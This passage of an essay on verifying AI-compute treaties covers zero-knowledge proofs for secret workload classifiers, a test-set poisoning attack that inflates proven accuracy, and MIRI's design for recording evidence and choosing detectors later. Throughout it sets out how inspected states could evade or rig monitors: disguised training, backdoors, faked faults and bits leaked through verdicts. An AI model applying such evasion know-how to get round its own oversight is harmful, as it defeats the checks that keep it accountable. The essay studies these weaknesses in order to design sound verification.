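The agency could keep every detector secret and give a zero-knowledge proof that the one it committed to classifies an agreed set of recordings correctly. But if the agency knows the recordings beforehand, it can cheat without breaking any cryptography, as *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows. It adds the test examples, correctly labelled, to the training data and surrounds each with near-copies that carry the wrong label. An honest training program then produces a decision tree that is right on the test examples and wrong on most others. In the paper's experiments, such a model could have a proven accuracy of over 99% on the test data but score below 30% on new data from the same source. Common statistical tests of the training data did not detect the manipulation, and a proof of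 honest training would not detect it either, because the program runs correctly and only the data is altered.

Luck and colleagues found that six of nine published proof systems were at least partly vulnerable to this attack. Their remedy is for the maker to commit to the model before the auditor draws new test examples at random. The maker then proves the model's accuracy on those examples.

They also calculate how many examples the auditor needs. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate, n the number of examples and δ a margin for chance. The model passes if its measured error is at most t + δ. If its true error is above t + 2δ, the probability that it passes anyway is at most

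2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 examples and a margin of two percentage points, this is about 0.0007. If the treaty tolerated 3% errors, a pass would mean that the true error rate was almost certainly below 7%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 40,000 examples. If each example is a thirty-second window of telemetry, collecting them would take 333 hours of chip time, which is feasible.

But the formula assumes independent examples, and windows from the same run are similar. If each run counted only once, a test on 1,404 runs, the size of Rahman and Tajdari's whole collection, would show with the same confidence only that the error rate was below about 14%.

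The inspected state should not draw the examples itself, because it could use them to try out a disguise. The parties could more safely agree on a large pool of programs and use a joint random seed to pick some of them after the agency has committed to the detector. The agency would need new recordings each time, since it could train the next detector on any it had already seen.

A detector with a 1% error rate would comfortably pass a test of average accuracy even if all its errors fell on one military program, or if it contained a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the test. Testing each country's chips separately would catch the broadest kinds of bias, but only a test aimed at the affected workload would catch narrower ones.

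### What the proofs cost

Zero-knowledge proofs take much less computation for decision trees than for large neural networks. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a set of trees was trained correctly on committed data, without revealing the trees or the data. It also reports how much computation a 2020 method by Zhang, Fang and colleagues needs to prove a tree's accuracy. *ExpProof* (2025) shows how to prove that an explanation of a hidden model's decision is genuine, which might interest a state that wants to know why it set off an alarm. For comparison, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) reports times for proofs about separate parts of a language model.

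| What the proof covers | Size of the task | Time to produce it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one decision tree | 1,029 nodes, 5,000 test examples | About 4 minutes | Zhang and colleagues |
| Training of a random forest | 64 trees, 16 features, 16,384 examples | 6 to 10 minutes | Melissaris and colleagues |
| Training of a random forest | 64 trees, 16 features, 262,144 examples | 26 to 53 minutes | Melissaris and colleagues |
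| Explanation of a random forest's decision | 300 neighbouring examples | 2 to 8.5 minutes | *ExpProof* |
| One multiplication step in a language model | A single component | 57 hours | *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* |

For the training proofs, the lower figure is for a fast local network and the higher one is for a slower long-distance connection. Checking a finished proof can be much faster than making it, and for the explanations, checking took less than half a second.

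Rahman and Tajdari's collection has about 14,000 windows, which is close to the size of the smaller training task. Proving the training of their 400 trees on 166 features would take about six hours on a local network, if the time grows in proportion to the number of trees and the number of features. With 500 branches per tree instead of 31, it might take four days, which would be acceptable for a detector that the agency replaces every three months.

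Proving individual verdicts takes more computation in total. At the 2020 speed, one tree takes about a twentieth of a second per window, so 400 trees take twenty seconds. One computer could prove 1,000 verdicts in under six hours, but proving every verdict for a site with 100,000 GPUs would take about 67,000 computers. These estimates leave out calculating the features, which the proof must include if the agency keeps the features secret. But Melissaris and colleagues report that a later method cut the number of multiplications more than fiftyfold.

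Secure computation would need roughly 34 gigabytes of traffic for each window, whereas the 2020 accuracy proof for one decision tree was 287 kilobytes for all 5,000 examples. Spot checks with proofs therefore look practical, but they let the agency read the telemetry.

The proof software can contain errors. Such systems calculate with remainders, so −2 and 15, for instance, are the same number modulo 17. Melissaris and colleagues found that a cheating prover could exploit this in earlier systems to reverse the result of a comparison, the operation that decision trees are built from. They added checks to prevent it. Their fast proofs are also interactive, so only the party that takes part can rely on them. An agency that wanted to convince the rest of the world would need a publicly checkable proof. The older system that they used as a benchmark offers this, but it took about eighteen minutes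 on the smaller forest, compared with six for the new one.

### When to open the old detectors

Even with proofs, people would have to open a detector to settle some doubts, such as whether its training examples were fair. The agency could therefore promise to open each detector some time after retiring it, which would also discourage its makers from rigging it.

Opening a detector also helps evaders get past its successor. Rahman and Tajdari's retrained classifier still missed more than half of one family of disguises that an evader had designed with access to the old version. An agency that opened each detector on the day it was replaced would give every inspected state the same access without spying. If it replaced detectors quarterly and opened each one two years after retiring it, the newest one a state had read would be at least nine versions behind the one in use. Nobody has measured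 how much such an old version would help an evader, which depends on how much the agency changes its examples and features.

A state accused of cheating will not wait two years for full disclosure. The agency could give it a zero-knowledge proof immediately, let a small panel that both governments trust read the detector within weeks, and disclose everything later. The agency could also commit separately to the threshold, the trees and the training examples, and show the panel only the part in dispute.

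American courts show how easily delayed disclosure fails. Judges temporarily seal surveillance orders so that suspects don't find out about them. According to Frankle and colleagues, courts forget many of these orders, so the seals become permanent. The public can't ask to see an order without knowing it exists. The system Frankle and colleagues propose would put a commitment to each order on a public ledger, where the court could also post the seal's expiry date. If the court then decided against release, that refusal would be public, as MIT News points out. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) extends the idea to cases where both the rules and the records are secret, using a ledger that nobody can back-date.

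### If the agency refuses, or a state leaves

The agency may be unwilling or unable to open its commitment. It might destroy θ, or might have committed to a meaningless file in the first place. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could punish a refusal to open it and assume the worst about the missing file, much as American courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

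In a treaty, assuming the worst about the agency would presumably mean cancelling the alarms raised by the unopened detector. A state facing such an alarm would then have a reason to prevent the opening. It could bribe an official to delete the padding r, without which nobody can verify θ, or use its influence over the agency to block disclosure. Rechecking the stored telemetry with another detector would be better than cancelling the alarms automatically.

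Backups would also make a refusal harder. The agency can hand out copies of r fairly safely if θ is a whole forest, because r alone doesn't reveal the trees. It should not do so if θ is a threshold, because anyone with r could find the threshold in 1,000 attempts. The agency could also encrypt a copy of θ and split the key among several holders, who would release their shares on a date set by the treaty. Choosing how many shares to require would involve the same compromise as in guarding the classifier's key.

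A state that withdraws from the agreement is no longer subject to the detector, but it could pass the disclosed detector to an ally that the agency still inspects. If the agency cancelled the disclosure, the departing state could claim that the detector had been rigged, and nobody could disprove it. One compromise is for the trusted panel to open the versions used on that state's chips and publish only its conclusions, while the remaining members receive the full files on the original date.

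If only two states had signed, either one's withdrawal would end the inspections and remove the main reason to protect the current detector. Its recordings of disguises could still be valuable, because the two states might later want to negotiate a new agreement. Before the first detector goes into use, the treaty should therefore settle who keeps θ and r after a withdrawal, because the two governments are unlikely to agree once one of them is leaving.

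## The MIRI design: recording the evidence first and choosing the detector later

A treaty agency that relies on a hidden detector has to keep it secret for as long as it is in use. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system that would let inspectors choose the detector after the workloads have ended. MIRI published this working draft in June 2026, partly to invite corrections from engineers and policy experts. It assumes that the inspected state may be cheating with the help of all its companies, and that the inspecting state may be trying to steal models and customer data.

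### Hashes leave and the data stays

AI servers receive questions and send out answers over optical fibre. In Cankaya's design, a network tap copies all traffic on the fibre between a group of servers and the outside world. It divides the traffic into groups of packets and computes a hash of each group. Nobody can reprogram the tap. Its circuits don't interpret the contents of the traffic, so they can't detect where one answer ends and the next begins.

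The inspecting state receives only the hashes. They don't reveal what the servers sent and received, but they make any later change to that record detectable. The inspected state keeps the traffic and lists what each sequence of hashes represents, such as a customer's question or a file download. The inspecting state doesn't have to trust this list, because it can check samples later.

The inspected state has to make sure that the tap sends out only hashes. A splitter, little more than two fused strands of glass, gives the state a copy of the tap's output to compare with hashes it has computed itself. The state then converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any message hidden in the light, and forwards the hashes in batches to remove any message hidden in their timing. Another splitter lets the tap confirm that the state forwarded the hashes unchanged.

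The taps also sign the hashes, and Simmons showed in the 1980s that a signature can carry a hidden message. The states could prevent this by using a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each hash, so that no message could be hidden in the choice of signature.

### Three computers in a sealed room

Days or years later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The inspected state delivers the data to a sealed room that might hold only three racks of equipment. Harack and colleagues would send such data to a neutral data centre, but Cankaya puts the room inside the inspected state's facility so confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

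Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The room therefore contains at least three separate computers, with different suppliers and different software. The inspected state trusts one, the inspecting state trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Splitters give all three the same inputs, and each computer does the same work:

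1. It checks that the data matches the hashes.
2. It reruns the declared workload, for example by giving the same question to the same model, and compares the answer with the recorded one.
3. It runs screening software, which might decide whether the workload was training or whether the model was on an approved list.

A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree, and both states see it. If the computers find nothing wrong, the verdict might contain only the hashes they checked. If they find a violation, it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

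A state that can't make fast AI chips could use foreign ones for the rerun, even if it doesn't trust them. A small device that it does trust would give the foreign chip the input but not the recorded output, then compare the chip's output with the record. Without the recorded output, a corrupt chip couldn't fake a match.

The rerun has to reproduce the original output exactly. Chips round off numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. The operator must therefore record details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many questions the chip processed together. A reader of the LessWrong version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, objected that requiring exact reproducibility on every system would be ruinously slow. Cankaya replied that inference software usually gives identical results under identical conditions.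 The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

Hidden training might produce no traffic for the tap to record. The inspectors could fill a machine's memory with random data and demand random pieces of it within a time limit, which would leave no room for a hidden model. They could also compare the number of answers the chips produced with the number they could have produced. For a workload classifier, it would be more direct to record telemetry too and hash it the same way.

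### Cheating against a detector that does not exist

An operator can only disguise forbidden training while it is running, because any later change to the record would be detected once the hashes have been sent. If the inspectors write their detector a year later, the disguise works only when the operator has correctly guessed what that detector would miss.

The detector need not exist when the evidence is recorded, so nobody has to guard it then, and there is nothing for a spy to steal or an official to sell. Even if a detector has leaked, inspectors can recheck the old record with a new one. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, retraining raised detection of white-box disguises from as little as 6% to averages of 43% and 87%, and to 100% once the defender had examples.

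Stored evidence gives inspectors time to get those examples. Suppose an engineer defects three years after a forbidden run and explains how the operator disguised it. The inspectors could recreate the disguise, train a classifier to recognise it and search the old telemetry.

A cheater can still make an educated guess about future detectors. It can follow public research, build several classifiers and use only disguises that evade all of them by a wide margin. It could also steal drafts or lists of ideas from the inspectors' laboratory. Choosing the detector late helps the inspectors only to the extent that they later find something the cheater didn't expect.

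### Olympic samples that became positive years later

The International Olympic Committee already uses this approach. It has stored athletes' samples since the 2004 Games in Athens so that laboratories can retest them when methods improve. It extended the storage period from eight years to ten after the 2016 Games in Rio de Janeiro, according to its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*.

Retests of 2,727 samples from the 2012 Olympics in London revealed 73 doping violations, according to *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) by the International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs the Olympic anti-doping programme. The IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. The ITA attributes most of the cases to a steroid test that laboratories did not have when they first analysed the samples. Retests of 1,053 samples from the 2008 Games in Beijing had led to 65 cases by August 2017,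 according to the German Sport University Cologne's *IOC - Retests for Beijing 2008 and London 2012*.

Russian athletes accounted for 21 of the 73 London cases. The Moscow laboratory could tell from its private tests which athletes would appear clean in London in 2012, but not which would still appear clean after another four or eight years of research.

Retesting the Rio samples produced far fewer positives. The programme had found ten when the ITA (2026) described it as nearly complete in January, and an ITA notice (2026) added one more in March. One likely reason is that the Rio laboratory already had the improved steroid test in 2016 (ITA, 2023). Stored evidence is most valuable when detection has improved a lot since the first check. The ITA chose the samples by risk instead of at random, so these results don't show how common doping was.

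### How many records to check

AI inspectors could sample at random, and they would need surprisingly few checks. Suppose a share p of the records contains violations, and the inspectors check n of them. Each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on an honest record. The probability of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the records contain violations, 300 checks will find at least one with a probability of 95.1%. If only 0.1% do, it takes 3,000 checks to reach 95.0%. The total number of records hardly matters, so the same 3,000 checks are enough for a million records or a billion.

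Even a small share of a large site can be a lot of computing. In a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, 0.1% is 100 chips, which could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about four months. If every chip produces the same number of records, inspectors could have a 95% chance of catching this run with 3,000 checks, or about 26 a day over those months. At a site with a million chips, the same run would use only 0.01% of the capacity, and inspectors would need about 30,000 checks for the same chance of catching it.

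The formula assumes that every check recognises a violation when it lands on one. If a detector recognises only a share d of them, and its misses are independent, the probability becomes

1 − (1 − dp)^n

With d = 43%, the chance that 300 checks will catch a 1% violation rate falls from 95% to about 73%. With d = 6%, the chance is about 16%, and the inspectors would need roughly 5,000 checks to get back to 95%. In practice the misses are unlikely to be independent, so even 5,000 checks might miss every violation.

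False alarms are also a problem. If a classifier with a 3% false-alarm rate checks 300 records, three of which contain violations, it will raise about nine false alarms. Rerunning declared inference should raise far fewer, because the rerun either reproduces the recorded answer or doesn't.

### The detector reaches the inspected state's computer

The sealed room would be a poor place to keep a classifier secret for long. The three computers can check one another only if they all have the same data and software, so when the inspectors send in their classifier, a splitter delivers a copy to the computer that the inspected state trusts and may have built.

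Encryption would not solve this problem, because each computer needs a key to run the classifier, and the inspected state could build a computer whose key it already knew. The state may also watch the cable into the room to check that signals travel only inwards, so it could record the encrypted classifier there and decrypt it later.

Cross-checking exposes the classifier to the inspected state, which protects that state from improper tests. The state accepts the verdict because its own computer ran the same program on the same data and got the same result. If its computer didn't have the classifier, the state could check only that the output was one bit, and a hidden program could use that bit to report a military secret.

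Under Cankaya's alternative to the sealed room, the inspected state would run the checks itself and give zero-knowledge proofs of the results. This would expose the classifier even more directly, because the proofs hide the data but not the program, so the state would have to know any classifier it ran. Proving one answer from a language model with 13 billion weights takes a single data-centre GPU about 13 minutes, but 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove enough answers in a day to show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of the inference broke the rules.

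The three computers could instead run the classifier by secure computation, with each holding only part of it. The three-party method described earlier would be practical inside one room, where an ordinary ten-gigabit connection could carry its traffic for 1,000 telemetry windows in under two minutes. However, the inspected state could still read the classifier by colluding with the third party, and it would lose the assurance it gets from running the whole program itself.

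### A secret that has to last only a few weeks

Without secure computation, the inspecting state should assume that its rival has a copy of every classifier it has used. The classifier can still be secret until the evidence is fixed, and the choice of records can be secret until the inspectors ask for them. The states could protect both by following a fixed order:

1. The recording devices send out hashes of the traffic and telemetry for, say, January to March.
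2. In April, the inspecting state finishes a new classifier and publishes a commitment to it.
3. It names a random sample of the hashes.
4. The inspected state delivers the matching data, and the three computers check it against the hashes.
5. The inspecting state sends in the classifier.

In the MIRI design, unlike in the scheme by Kroll and colleagues, the evidence is recorded before the classifier is chosen, but the inspecting state still commits to the classifier before it names the sample. If the classifier were entered before the data, the inspected state could read it, work out which records would fail and claim to have lost them.

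By the end of April, the inspected state would know how the classifier worked. It could design disguises against that classifier for April to June, but it would face a new one in July. The disguises would be much less reliable against the new classifier, as long as it looked for something different.

A small team in each inspecting state would protect its own version of the classifier for a few weeks, so this arrangement needs no permanent international custodian. The third party would supply a computer and would not have to keep anything secret from the inspected state, although its computer would handle that state's confidential data.

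A third party might be hard to find. Cankaya advises a state not to trust any chip it did not make and assemble at home. If the third party applied the same rule, it would need its own chip industry, and few countries outside the two rival camps have one.

### Verdicts that come too late

Soslan Daurov, a Belarusian wrestler, gave a sample in August 2016, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport disqualified his Rio results in September 2026, according to the ITA. Sports officials can correct rankings after a ten-year delay, but a government that has trained a forbidden model can copy it and use it for years before the verdict.

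A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day, so even weekly checks might come too late to stop a run. Cankaya relies mainly on deterrence, following the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A state that wants to remain undetected should not cheat if the probability of detection times the penalty for being caught exceeds the expected gain. But a government that expected a decisive military advantage might accept almost any later penalty. Cankaya concedes in a footnote to the LessWrong version that consequences would have to be "enforced in time".

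Inspectors could run a simpler classifier continuously and use the stored record for slower, better checks. The continuous classifier would bring back the custody problem, because operators would still be choosing their disguises while it ran. A leak of its parameters would do less damage than usual, though, since a disguise that evaded it would still have to get past the later checks.

### Lost records and convenient faults

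The ITA will keep the samples from the 2026 Winter Olympics in its own storage facility for up to ten years (ITA, 2026). In the MIRI design, the inspected state keeps the evidence. If it can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check, so it couldn't make itself look innocent by destroying records, as the Moscow laboratory did. But a state might plausibly blame the missing data on a disk failure.

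Any allowance for accidentally lost records would help a cheater. If the agreement excused the loss of 0.1% of records, an operator with 100,000 chips could delete everything from the 100 that had done forbidden training. Requiring two copies in separate buildings and excusing no losses would be safer. If each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of being lost, both copies would be lost for only one record in a million, and 3,000 checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding one of those records.

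Telemetry takes little storage space. Nine readings a second from each of 100,000 chips, at four bytes per reading, would come to about 1.1 petabytes in ten years, which fits on around fifty large hard disks. Network traffic takes far more space, and Cankaya lists the traffic's actual composition as an open question.

Either state could also have its computer in the room fake a fault. A verdict needs agreement, so the inspected state's computer could block an unfavourable one by disagreeing. This would trigger an investigation, but so would a real fault. Suppose 1% of the records contain violations, the inspectors check 300 a day, and the agreement excuses three faults a day. On most days, the inspected state could pass off every violation in the sample as a fault. The inspecting state could have its computer disagree only when the data contained a certain secret, which would send one bit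 of information home. Repeating each failed check on spare computers would make both tricks harder.

### What an alarm teaches each side

Several readers of the LessWrong post worried about false alarms. If the screening software often flags honest work, a cheater can keep its violations rare enough to look like ordinary errors, and inspectors will learn to ignore the alarms. One reader added that the false-alarm rate is a property of the detector, so better diplomacy can't remove it. Cankaya accepts that inspectors can't tell from a mismatch whether the cause was cheating, faulty software or a stray cosmic ray. The paper calls for an agreed procedure that identifies the cause, but doesn't say what that procedure would be.

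The inspected state could also learn about the detector from false alarms. Both states see the verdict, which may identify the suspicious data. The inspected state has that data, so each such alarm gives it a labelled example, which is much more informative than a verdict on a whole site. It would learn little more this way if its computer had already received the classifier, but if the states hid the classifier by secure computation, the alarms would gradually reveal how it worked. If the room reported only the number of alarms in each batch, the inspected state would learn less, but neither state would know which workload to investigate.

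### Parts that nobody has built

The design has not been built. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but nobody has built the tamper-resistant version that a treaty would need. It is also unclear how to install and power the equipment without giving one state a chance to sabotage it. A government could also build a replica of the equipment and practise attacks on it in secret.

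The system also can't monitor a data centre that the inspecting state doesn't know about. When a reader pointed this out, Cankaya agreed that finding such sites was very important but left it outside the paper. The paper also leaves open a question that directly affects the classifier, which is how a device can securely send the inspectors' software into the room before a splitter copies it to the three computers.
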